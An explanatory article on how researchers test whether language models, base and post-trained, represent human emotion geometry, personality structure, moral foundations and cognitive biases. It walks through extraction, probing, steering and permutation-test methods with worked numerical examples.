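# Which Human Psychological Structures Language Models Learn from Pretraining Text

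## What it means for a model to learn human psychology from text

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers build one by running trillions of words through it and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. During this training, they don't explicitly teach it which emotions are alike or which moral concerns go together. But researchers have found that models arrange psychological concepts in ways that resemble findings about people, and that some of their choices show familiar human errors.

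In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) studied Gemma 2 27B, a language model Google released in 2024. Hollowell took the version trained only to predict text and ran it on 205,200 short stories, each about a character with one of 171 emotions. To get a direction for each emotion, Hollowell averaged the model's activations (the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text) for that emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. Grouping the directions into ten families by similarity put "joyful" with "cheerful" and "delighted", and "grief-stricken" with "heartbroken" and "miserable". The directions varied most along a line from "optimistic", "kind" and "cheerful" at one end to "terrified", "hysterical" and "frightened" at the other.

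People produce much the same line when they rate emotion words for pleasantness. The psychologists James Russell and Albert Mehrabian published such ratings in 1977, and 45 of their words are also on Hollowell's list. For those words, position on the model's line correlated with the human pleasure rating at r = 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found that the directions for joy and sadness point away from each other in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a finished assistant made by Anthropic. Claude wrote the stories used for the Gemma result, so strictly that result concerns how Gemma represents emotion as Claude writes it.

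### From text prediction to assistant

Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens; "happy" is a single token, while "grief-stricken" takes several. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each token that might follow. Its penalty is −log P(actual next token | preceding tokens), which is smaller when the model gave the actual next token a higher probability. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to lower this penalty. Gemma 2 27B was pretrained on 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web documents, code and science articles, according to Google DeepMind's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024).

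Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. A model that tracks such states will predict the next words better. This argument makes it plausible that models represent emotions, but it leaves open how deep the representation goes, since simple statistics about which words occur together already contain some of the same structure.

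Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text reliably. It has not yet been trained to take turns or follow instructions, so *The Assistant Axis* (2026) had to supply the opening of a self-description and let the base model finish it. Giving a base model a personality questionnaire is difficult for the same reason.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For Gemma 2, Google first trained the models on example prompts and responses. A larger model wrote most of the responses. Google then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on people's preferences between answers, scores the first model's answers. Researchers disagree about how much of the assistant's character is new at this point. On one view, called the persona selection model, post-training mostly selects and refines a character that the base model could already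 write.

### Four structures from psychology

The circumplex model of affect arranges emotions in a circle around two axes, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is). *Datasets for Valence and Arousal Inference* (2025) gives the example of anger and excitement, which are both high in arousal but differ in valence. Russell proposed the circle in 1980, but Charles Osgood and colleagues had found similar axes in the 1950s when they studied how people judge the meaning of words in general. Not all psychologists accept that two axes are enough. Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner, for instance, found 27 categories of emotion in people's reports of their own feelings. Recovering the circle therefore shows only that a model matches one influential account of human emotion.

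The Big Five are broad factors of personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a proneness to distress). They come from correlations in how many people rate themselves on a long list of traits. People who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves outgoing, for example, and the ratings fall into roughly five groups. Because the structure describes how people differ from one another, it is awkward to look for in a model, which is a single respondent. A researcher has to choose a substitute for the sample of people, such as a set of simulated persons, many different models, or the trait words themselves.

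Moral Foundations Theory holds that moral judgment draws on several partly separate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty sometimes added. According to Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, the theory predicts that care and fairness will group together as "individualizing" concerns, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" ones. A rival account, the Theory of Dyadic Morality, traces all moral judgment to perceived harm. Data from people fall between the two, because studies often find several dimensions that are correlated with each other. Yu and colleagues treat the separability of the foundations inside language models as support for Moral Foundations Theory. But a model could separate loyalty from sanctity merely because people write about them in different words.

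A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a standard of rational judgment. In anchoring, people who have just seen an arbitrary high number give higher estimates of an unrelated quantity than people who have seen a low one. In framing, people choose differently between the same options when the outcomes are described as lives lost instead of lives saved.

Emotions can be more or less similar to one another, as can traits and moral concerns, so a researcher can compare a model's table of similarities with one from people. A bias such as anchoring has no such table, so the researcher instead gives the model two versions of one problem that differ only in something that should not matter, and measures how far the answers move. The two kinds of evidence can disagree, since a model might have a clear internal direction for the topic of anchoring, picked up from psychology textbooks, but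 show no anchoring in its own estimates.

### Representing, using and having

Saying that a model "has learned" human emotions or morals can mean at least three things, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

Learning a psychological structure may mean only that the model represents it, with activations that arrange the concepts roughly as people do. The Gemma result is of this kind. Hollowell states that all the evidence is observational and does not show that pushing the model along an emotion direction would change what it writes.

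Learning a psychological structure may mean that the model uses it when producing text. To test this, a researcher has to intervene on the model. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. They then added an emotion direction to the model's activations while it processed some of the activities. The "blissful" direction raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. This is good evidence that the model uses the structure, though the model had been post-trained. Evidence from outputs alone is weaker than it looks, because a model can give human-sounding moral answers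 by imitating surface patterns in its training text, with no stable organization behind them. Yu and colleagues call this "moral mimicry".

It may also mean that the model itself has the trait or feeling. This does not follow from either of the other claims, and one of Sofroniew and colleagues' tests shows why. A user writes that they feel great after just taking Tylenol and that all their pain is gone. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, activation along the "terrified" direction rose, although the user reported no terror. The direction responds to the danger in the situation, just as it would respond to a frightened character in a novel. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a lasting emotional state belonging to the assistant, although they allow that the model could track one in some other way. They use the term "functional emotions"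 and state that these do not imply subjective experience.

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) summarizes work by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, who extracted a "pain direction" from 25 models. The direction separated painful sentences from matched controls about equally well in base and post-trained models. But a model needs to distinguish sentences about pain from other sentences to predict text well, whether or not it feels pain.

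Traits are slightly easier to establish in a model than feelings. If agreeableness is just a disposition to behave agreeably, then a model's behavior across many situations can show whether it has the trait in that limited sense. But activations, questionnaire answers and choices don't settle whether a model feels anything.

### Why "pretraining alone" is hard to secure

To show that a structure comes from pretraining, a researcher would ideally study a model that has had no other training. Base models are the obvious candidates, but they are less purely pretrained than the name suggests.

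The Allen Institute for AI documents its training in unusual detail, so its Olmo 3 models show the problem well. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of training for the base model: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on another 100 billion, and a final stage that teaches it to handle long documents. To prepare the model for post-training, the midtraining data include instruction data and "thinking traces", the step-by-step reasoning that some models write before they answer. Midtraining is under 2 percent of the total, but it comes late, and the developers chose its contents to change what the model can do. A researcher who downloads "Olmo 3 Base" therefore gets a model that has already trained on the kind of material used to train assistants.

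Pretraining text can contain answers written by language models even when a developer adds no synthetic data. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it trained its V3 base model only on plain web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which its own model may have learned indirectly. Any developer who crawls the recent web runs the same risk. Filtering also changes the text. Google removed some of Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances", so the model did not see an unfiltered sample of what people write.

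Google trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 by distillation, which it says it used "instead of next token prediction". A larger model, the teacher, gives a probability P_T(x) to each possible next token x, and the smaller model, the student, learns to minimize −Σ P_T(x) log P_S(x), where P_S is the student's own probability. The student learns to match the teacher's full probability distribution rather than to predict the token that came next in the document, as in ordinary pretraining, so whatever shaped the teacher can also influence the student. Google's account of the method describes the teacher only as a large model. Google trained the 27B version, used in the opening example, without a teacher.

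Often nobody outside the company that trained a model can check what text it learned from. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and could say only that the undisclosed training data "likely included sentiment-laden text".

This probably matters little for valence. In 2017, years before chatbot transcripts filled the web, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a small network only to predict the next byte of text, and it developed a single unit that tracked sentiment. Distillation does not seem to be the source either. In Hollowell's comparison of Gemma 2 models, the distilled 2B and 9B versions and the undistilled 27B arrange the 171 emotions almost identically, with agreement above .99, where 1 means identical. But distillation does make it hard to isolate the effect of size, because the largest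 model was also trained differently.

The worry is more serious for personality because, even before post-training, a base model could pick up an assistant's profile from web pages where chatbots describe themselves as helpful and even-tempered. The best remedy at present is to use a model like Olmo 3, whose developers have released the data and intermediate checkpoints from each stage, so that a researcher can measure a structure before midtraining begins. Even then, the web text of the first stage may contain machine-written pages. A result from a base model usually supports the claim that a structure was there before post-training, but showing that the model learned it from human writing alone requires more evidence.

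### Questions to put to any claim

1. What did the researchers measure (activations, questionnaire answers or choices), and was the model a base model or a post-trained one?
2. Which human findings does the pattern match, and how closely? For emotion, a match on pleasantness alone leaves arousal unexplained. For personality and morality, the relations among traits or concerns matter more than average scores.
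3. If the claim concerns a bias, does the base model already show it, or did later training add it?
4. Would word statistics give the same result? A static embedding, which assigns one fixed vector to each word whatever the sentence, may already contain the pattern.
5. Does the structure survive post-training, and in what form?
6. Do the model's choices match those that people make, and does a base model match them better or worse than an assistant?
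7. Does the structure predict what the model itself goes on to do, and does its behavior change when researchers alter the structure directly?

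## How to measure a psychological structure in a model

A researcher comparing a model's table of similarities with one from people starts with the human table, because it determines what a match would mean. Ratings of emotion words for pleasantness and arousal are one common source. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an online quiz in which volunteers rated some 2,000 fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". Two traits count as similar in its table if characters rated high on one tend to be rated high on the other. The table is very reliable. When Geng and colleagues repeatedly split the rating sessions at random, the tables from the two halves correlated at .998 on average. But the table describes people's impressions of characters, and the traits in these impressions may correlate more neatly than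 those of real people do.

### From texts to directions

The researcher next needs texts that express each concept without naming it, since otherwise the activations may reflect only the word. The prompt can forbid the word and its synonyms, but the model writing the texts may still use them. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), which applies the emotion-story recipe to static word vectors, discarded 493 of 1,300 generated texts, almost all because they named an emotion. Topics should also match across concepts. If all the grief stories take place in hospitals, the "grief" direction may partly represent hospitals.

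The model then processes each text while the researcher saves the model's activations. Gemma 2 27B has 46 layers, and each produces 4,608 numbers per token. To get one list of numbers per text, researchers pick a layer and either average its numbers over tokens or take those for the last token. Hollowell averaged from the 50th token onward, when a story's emotion should be clear.

The simplest way to turn these lists into directions is a difference of means. If μ_e is the average activation over all texts for emotion e, and there are n emotions, the direction is

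v_e = μ_e − (1/n) Σ_k μ_k

The subtraction removes whatever all the texts share, such as being English prose. For a trait with opposite poles, researchers usually subtract the average for one pole from the average for the other.

Some of what remains can still have nothing to do with emotion. Angry stories might contain more dialogue, for example. To remove such differences, researchers use principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points varies most, then the line at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. They run it on activations from emotionally neutral texts, keep enough components p_1, p_2, … to explain half of the variance there, and subtract each direction's share of them:

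v′_e = v_e − Σ_k (v_e · p_k) p_k

Here each p_k has length 1, and the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the products. In Hollowell's study, this step removed 18 percent of the variance in the directions. The cutoff of one half is a convention that later studies adopted from Sofroniew and colleagues.

A linear probe is an alternative to the difference of means. It is a classifier that computes w · h + b from an activation h and predicts that the concept is present if the result is positive. Training adjusts the weights w and the number b until the probe separates texts with the concept from texts without it, and w then serves as the direction. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained a separate probe for each of six moral foundations, using pairs of moral and neutral sentences.

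### Comparing the directions with human data

Researchers usually measure how alike two directions are by their cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 when u and v point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

One way to compare the result with human data is to run principal component analysis on the directions and correlate each concept's position on the first component with human ratings of, say, pleasantness. This identifies a particular axis but ignores everything off it. The other way is to list the similarity of every pair of concepts in the human table, list the model's similarities in the same order, and correlate the two lists. This correlation, called the Mantel statistic, doesn't require the two sides to have the same units or number of dimensions.

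An ordinary significance test would be wrong here because each concept appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The Mantel test instead shuffles the concept labels on one side, recomputes the correlation, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of labelings, including the true one, that give a correlation at least as high as the true labeling does. Geng and colleagues compared 385 traits, which make 73,920 pairs, and found a correlation of .765. Shuffled labels gave correlations centered on zero with a standard deviation of .0037, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Near-synonyms might explain the result, because a model that captured only similarities like the one between "friendly" and "warm" would still get some of the table right. But when they dropped pairs from clusters of traits that people treat as almost interchangeable, the correlation fell only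 to .708.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, people rate joy, calm, anger and sadness for valence and arousal from −5 to 5, and each of the model's activations consists of only two numbers.

| Emotion | Human rating (valence, arousal) | Mean activation | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | (4, 3) | (23, 12) | (3, 2) |
| Calm | (4, −3) | (23, 9) | (3, −1) |
| Anger | (−3, 4) | (18, 13) | (−2, 3) |
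| Sadness | (−4, −3) | (16, 6) | (−4, −4) |

The average of the four activations is (20, 10), and subtracting it from each activation gives the directions. Before the subtraction, every pair has a cosine above .96, and even joy and sadness look nearly identical, with a cosine of .99. Afterward, their cosine is −.98.

For joy and calm, the human similarity is (4×4 + 3×(−3)) / (5×5) = 7/25 = .28. The model's is (3×3 + 2×(−1)) / (√13 × √10) = 7/11.4 = .61. The same calculation gives the similarities for the other five pairs.

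| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Joy and calm | .28 | .61 |
| Joy and anger | .00 | .00 |
| Joy and sadness | −1.00 | −.98 |
| Calm and anger | −.96 | −.79 |
| Calm and sadness | −.28 | −.45 |
| Anger and sadness | .00 | −.20 |

The two columns correlate at .94. A standard one-sided test that treated the six pairs as independent would give a p-value of about .003. A permutation test instead compares the correlations from all 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the four labels. The true labeling gives the highest correlation, so p = 1/24, or about .042, which is the lowest value this test can give with four labels.

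The second-highest correlation, .85, comes from swapping joy with calm and anger with sadness on the model's side, even though this exchanges every high-arousal emotion with a low-arousal one. The correlation stays high because most of the agreement comes from the two pairs of near-opposites, which the swap leaves intact. To show that a model gets arousal right, a researcher has to correlate an axis with arousal ratings directly.

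Five concepts can be labeled in 120 ways, so p can be as low as .008, but the lowest possible p also depends on the hypothesis. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether six moral foundations fall into the two groups of three that Moral Foundations Theory predicts. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so p could not go below .10. The failure to find the predicted groups is therefore weak evidence against them.

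### What can distort the geometry

Language models write most of the texts in these studies, and the choice of model can change the result. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two post-trained models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, write emotion stories, then ran both models on both sets. The first component matched human valence well whichever model wrote the stories, with peak correlations from .72 to .83. For arousal, neither model's correlation exceeded about .21 on Apertus's stories, but both exceeded .40 on Gemma's. A researcher with only the Apertus stories might have concluded that the models barely represent arousal.

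Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, found something similar in three models that process both images and text. Similarity tables from different models given the same material correlated at a median of .95, compared with .66 for tables from the same model given different materials. The materials included photographs of faces as well as stories, so the gap probably overstates the effect of changing only the writer.

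The choice of layer also matters. In Gemma-4-E4B, van der Ben and colleagues found that the match with valence was best at layers 13 and 16 of 42, then collapsed around layer 18. In Apertus-8B, the match was near zero for the first half of the network and then rose sharply. During Gemma's collapse, valence stopped being the main way in which the emotions differed, but the model had probably not lost the information, because its overall pattern of similarities changed little. Researchers who search for the layer that best matches the human data have to repeat the search for every shuffle in the permutation test, or the p-value will be too small. Hollowell avoided this by fixing the layer in advance, at two-thirds of the model's depth.

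Directions built from few examples can be unstable. Reblitz-Richardson had 64 training sentences per foundation and 2,049 numbers to fit, so many different probes could have separated the sentences perfectly. To check stability, the study used a bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the training pairs, with replacement, retrains the probe, and computes the cosine between the new direction and the original. After 200 repetitions per foundation at each layer, a direction counted as stable if its average cosine exceeded .8. This check measures only sampling noise. A stable direction will still be wrong if every text shares a quirk of the model that wrote it.

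Details of the extraction procedure that papers often leave out can change the results. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) changed eight settings at once, including the number of prompts, the token position and the method of centering. The old and new similarity tables for the same model were almost unrelated, with correlations of .02 for Mistral 7B and .03 for Llama 3.1 8B. Jeong describes one of the conditions inconsistently, so numerical precision may have changed as well. With one fixed procedure, the tables for models from five families correlated at .74 to .92. A low correlation between two studies may therefore reflect differences in procedure more than differences between the models.

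### Testing whether the model uses a direction

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but later layers may never use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing. A probe can also succeed by memorizing which words go with which label. To check for this, researchers assign words random labels and test whether the probe learns them just as easily, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. A linear probe misses information that the model stores in a nonlinear form, so its failure doesn't show that the information is absent.

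Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the information a probe uses differs from the information a model uses to answer. They took a probe that distinguishes true from false statements using the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and split those activations into thousands of simpler features with a second network, a sparse autoencoder. Removing features that both the probe and the model's answer depended on changed the answer for 13 to 27 percent of statements. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random ones changed 1 percent. The 13 to 27 percent is partly a result of the method, because the researchers chose those features for their influence on the answer. The 6 percent is more informative, because a researcher who looked only at the probe's weights would have picked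 mostly the same features.

Steering tests a direction by adding it to the activations while the model runs. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, use the formula

h ← h + c · s · v / ‖v‖

where s is the typical length of an activation at that layer and c sets the strength. Because c is a fraction of the typical length, the same value means roughly the same push in models whose activations differ in size. Too strong a push makes the text incoherent, so researchers have to check that the output still makes sense.

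Researchers who steer a model also need a control direction of the same length, since any large push might change the output. When Xing and colleagues steered a model as it processed photographs of faces, its judgment of the emotion changed for 47 percent of the images on average, but its judgment of gender changed for only 2 percent. Random directions had almost no effect on the probabilities it gave to the emotions. This shows that the directions can influence the model's judgments, but a model might respond to a push along a direction it does not normally use. Removing the direction tests normal use more directly. Xing and colleagues found that removing their emotion directions impaired emotion recognition much more than removing the same number of random ones.

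### Measuring from outputs

Researchers can also work from outputs alone, and must when a company keeps a model's activations private. To measure a cognitive bias, they subtract the average answer to one version of a problem (the control) from the average answer to another (the treatment). Whether the difference shows a bias depends on what it should be. In anchoring, it should be zero. In the base-rate problem, people read a description of someone drawn from a group of 100 that contains either 30 or 70 engineers, and judge how likely the person is to be an engineer. The odds should be about 5.4 times as high in the group with 70 engineers ((70/30) / (30/70)), but people adjust too little.

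A psychological test can be useless if the model already knows the answer. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) had models stand in for individual survey respondents and tested them for anchoring by asking for the number of African countries. Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95 percent of cases. This shows good recall, but testing whether a model is open to anchoring requires a quantity it can't simply remember.

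To measure the structure of personality in a model, a researcher can give it many descriptions of people, record the probability of each trait adjective as the next word, and look for adjectives whose probabilities rise and fall together. Suh and colleagues recovered factors corresponding to the Big Five this way in 2024, according to Geng and colleagues. This method suits base models because it only requires them to predict text.

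Questionnaires are poorly suited to base models. In pretraining text, a list of questions might continue with another question, a scoring key or an answer from anyone at all, so a model's continuation need not be an answer about itself. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models questions from a U.S. census survey and recorded the probabilities of the answer letters. The models favored particular letters, especially "A", whatever the question. When they averaged over different orders of the options to cancel out this bias, the base models' answers were split almost evenly among the options, even on questions where most Americans give the same answer. Post-trained models also favored "A".

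Researchers therefore recast prompts for base models as text to continue. Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced the usual instruction to play a harmful character with a third-person description, "Alex operates with intent to cause harm". They turned a question about what to do with a lost wallet into a sentence beginning "If Alex found his neighbor's wallet". The continuation shows how the model predicts Alex will behave, which may be quite different from how it would describe anyone else. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) describes another method, in which the researcher presents a situation and computes the probability of each of several ready-made replies. Longer replies tend to be less probable just because they contain more tokens, so the researcher has to adjust for length.

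### Whether human questionnaires are valid for models

Post-trained models usually answer questionnaires in the right format, but their scores may not measure what the same scores measure in people. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 post-trained models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. Some items are reversed, so a neurotic person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". If θ is a respondent's trait level, b is their tendency to choose one end of the scale regardless of the item, and m is the scale's midpoint, their average answer is θ + b on ordinary items and 2m − θ + b on reversed ones. Across respondents, the covariance of these two averages is var(b) − var(θ), which is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ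 mainly in the response tendency.

The correlations for the five traits ran from −.69 to −.82 among about 21,000 people and from +.61 to +.81 among the models. Meyer and colleagues calculate that the response tendency accounts for 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models and 9 to 16 percent of those between people. The post-trained assistants' estimated traits cluster near the midpoint, which suggests that the share for models is not high merely because they have similar personalities and so little else varies. If it were, one would expect these assistants to score as clearly agreeable and calm. The bias was weaker but still present in the most capable models. Meyer and colleagues did not test base models.

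The same tendency can make a bad questionnaire look good. Psychologists often judge a scale by Cronbach's alpha, which is high when answers to its items correlate. The models' alphas were .85 to .96, which would normally count as good, on scales where all or nearly all items were worded in the same direction. Consistency was about zero on scales that balanced ordinary and reversed items.

The factor structure, meaning which items group together and how strongly, also mostly fails to carry over. Dorner and colleagues (2023) gave a standard Big Five questionnaire to three models and did not find the five groups, according to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026). *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) reports that items in models' answers often group by whether they are scored forward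 or in reverse, rather than by the trait they are meant to measure. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single component explained 47 percent of the variance in scores. That component partly reflected how readily a model claims inner experiences and how far it avoids socially desirable answers. Two models with different empathy scores may therefore differ mainly in how readily they describe themselves as having feelings.

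The results are better when models imitate particular people. Zhang and Ma gave models a person's earlier survey answers and had them fill in a Big Five questionnaire as that person. In the first of their two studies, Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced the five groups of items however much information it received, and other models did so some of the time. But the strength of the links between items and traits never matched the human pattern in that study. This is a failure of measurement invariance, the requirement that a test measure the same thing in the same way in the populations being compared. Without it, a model and a person with the same score may not have the same level of the trait.

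*GYROval* (2026) reasonably objects that some survey researchers consider strict invariance too demanding, and that an established index of human values also fails it across countries. But models often fail at a more basic level by answering an item and its reverse in the same direction. The questionnaire format may still be causing these failures. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study that scored values from models' free-form writing instead of their questionnaire answers, and largely recovered the circular arrangement of values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz found in people.

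## Emotion: looking for valence and arousal in base models

Osgood and colleagues found their axes of meaning by having people rate words on scales between opposites, such as "good" to "bad" or "fast" to "slow". Evaluation (how good or bad a thing seems) and activity were among the main dimensions of the ratings. Russell and Mehrabian had 300 people rate 151 emotion terms on similar scales, and argued for three dimensions: pleasure, arousal and dominance (the feeling of being in control). Dominance, which Russell's circle leaves out, helps separate anger from fear, since both are unpleasant and high in arousal.

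In Russell's theory, pleasure and arousal describe "core affect", a feeling that varies continuously. As Sun, Yan and colleagues explain in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), core affect becomes an emotion when a person attributes it to a cause and names it. For example, a pleasant, activated state after an unexpected gift might become excitement. Studies of language models start from the names, so they can show whether a model relates named emotions to one another as people do, but they don't test for core affect itself.

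### The geometry in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. The topics were everyday situations, such as a neighbor who wants to install a fence or an athlete whose coach wants them to change position. Claude had to convey each emotion without naming it, through behavior, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances. The researchers checked the stories by reading ten for each of thirty emotions.

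They then ran the same model on the stories and extracted a direction for each emotion from a layer about two-thirds of the way through. The first principal component explained about 27 percent of the variance among the directions. For the 45 emotions with human ratings, position on this component correlated with pleasure at .81. The second component explained about 14 percent and correlated with arousal at .66. "Enthusiastic" and "outraged" were toward one end of it, and "nostalgic" and "fulfilled" were toward the other. At some layers, arousal was a mixture of the second and third components. The overall arrangement changed little from the early-middle layers onward.

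Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising. They expected a simple embedding model to show similar structure if applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words alone. They treated the geometry mainly as a check that their directions were sensible.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a post-trained assistant, so these correlations cannot show what it learned in pretraining. The researchers also ran Claude's base version, but they measured its activations along directions taken from the post-trained model, which assumes that the base model has the same directions. Testing that assumption requires extracting the directions directly from a base model.

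### The same procedure on a base model

Hollowell did this with Gemma 2 27B. To change only the model, Hollowell kept the 171 emotions, the topics, the story prompt and every other setting the Claude study had disclosed. Sofroniew and colleagues had not released their stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200. In a sample of 300, Hollowell judged that 298 clearly conveyed the intended emotion and that none named it, though no second reader checked these judgments.

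| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (post-trained) | Gemma 2 27B (base) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on first component | about 27% | 26.7% |
| Variance on second component | about 14% | 13.4% |
| First component and human valence | .81 | .72 |
| Second component and human arousal | .66 | .67 |

Gemma's lower valence correlation is not good evidence that post-training made Claude's emotions more human. The comparison uses only 45 rated emotions, so the 95 percent confidence interval for Gemma's valence correlation runs from .54 to .85, which includes Claude's figure. The interval for arousal runs from .48 to .80. Both of Gemma's correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, since none of 5,000 random shuffles of the labels matched them.

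Neither component was a blend of the two human dimensions. The first correlated with arousal at only −.13, and the second with pleasure at −.02. Individual emotions mostly fell where Russell's circle places them. "Playful" and "excited" were pleasant and activated, "outraged" and "nervous" were unpleasant and activated, and "depressed" and "sullen" were unpleasant and subdued.

Gemma produced this arrangement without any assistant training, so a model can acquire at least the valence axis without post-training. Neither study tested whether any component matches dominance, the third dimension in the human ratings. Hollowell suggests that Gemma's third component, which explains 11.6 percent of the variance, might.

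### Why arousal did not count as replicated

Gemma's arousal correlation was slightly higher than Claude's, but Hollowell did not count arousal as replicated. Hollowell required each axis to stay stable when the set of emotions or the layer changed, and arousal, unlike valence, did not.

Arousal matched the second principal component only when the analysis included all 171 emotions, not when Hollowell reran it on the 45 rated emotions alone. In random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation between arousal and the second component was .43, and the middle half of the results ranged from .19 to .65.

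The second component's correlation with arousal also depended on the layer. With the component's sign set by the same rule at every layer, the correlation was −.28 at layer 10, +.47 at layer 17 and −.41 at layer 26 (Hollowell numbers the 46 layers from 0). It stayed positive from layer 27 onward and peaked at .74 at layer 38. Up to layer 26, the first or third component matched arousal better than the second did.

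Despite this instability, Gemma seems to distinguish activated emotions from calm ones, even where this is not the second most important difference among them. At layer 31, the second and third components have similar shares of the variance, so a modest change in the word list can mix them or swap their order. At layer 26, the best combination of the two correlated with arousal at .71, compared with an absolute correlation of .41 for the second alone. Part of that gain is automatic, because a combination can't fit worse than one of its parts, but the difference is large.

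The choice of human ratings matters less. The second component correlated with arousal at .50 and .64 in two newer, larger sets of ratings, so the original result does not depend on the particular ratings collected in 1977.

Hollowell's criterion is therefore strict, and a looser one gives a different result. In later work on six Gemma 2 models, Hollowell required only that both correlations be statistically significant and that arousal's be the weaker. All six models passed, with arousal correlations from .36 to .67. Readers of a study that "found" or "failed to find" arousal should check whether it looked for arousal anywhere in the activations or only on the second component.

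### Soft families of emotions

Hollowell sorted the emotions into ten families using k-means, the method used in the Claude study. K-means starts from random group centers, then repeatedly assigns each emotion to the nearest center and moves each center to the middle of its group. One family contained 24 joyful emotions, another 17 kinds of anger, and another 29 kinds of fear and distress.

Many emotions changed families when the random starting point changed. Hollowell ran the sorting from 50 starting points and used the adjusted Rand index to compare the groupings. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree only by chance. The average was .686, and the lowest value for any pair of runs was .467. Prototypes such as the core anger words stayed together, while "embarrassed", "restless" and "bored" moved between families. "Infatuated" was the most extreme case,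 with one fairly close neighbor, "aroused", and only weak ties to everything else.

Because the family boundaries are this soft, a difference between two models' families means little. Gemma's groupings agreed with Claude's published families at .660 on average, almost as well as they agreed with one another. In the one grouping that Hollowell describes in detail, fear and astonishment are separate families, whereas Claude's fear family covers both. With another starting point, the boundary might well have fallen elsewhere.

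The pairwise similarities are more dependable because they involve no grouping. The cosine between "afraid" and "scared" was .987, and between "joyful" and "happy" .977. On average, about 7.6 of an emotion's ten nearest neighbors belonged to its own family, but this proportion is hard to compare across families of different sizes. Hollowell reports a proportion of only .28 for a family of four fatigue words, where the maximum was .30 because each word has only three possible neighbors within the family.

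### What changes at layers 22 to 26

To see how the arrangement develops, Hollowell compared each layer's table of similarities with layer 31's. The table below gives averages over groups of layers. The arousal column shows only the size of the correlation because its sign is unstable before layer 27.

| Layers | Similarity to layer 31 | Ten nearest neighbors shared with layer 31 | Valence | Arousal |
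|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | .887 | 6.93 | .465 | .229 |
| 12–21 | .898 | 7.09 | .476 | .245 |
| 22–26 | .978 | 8.82 | .685 | .272 |
| 27–34 | .999 | 9.76 | .735 | .646 |
| 35–40 | .998 | 9.55 | .735 | .729 |
| 41–45 | .949 | 8.47 | .648 | .646 |

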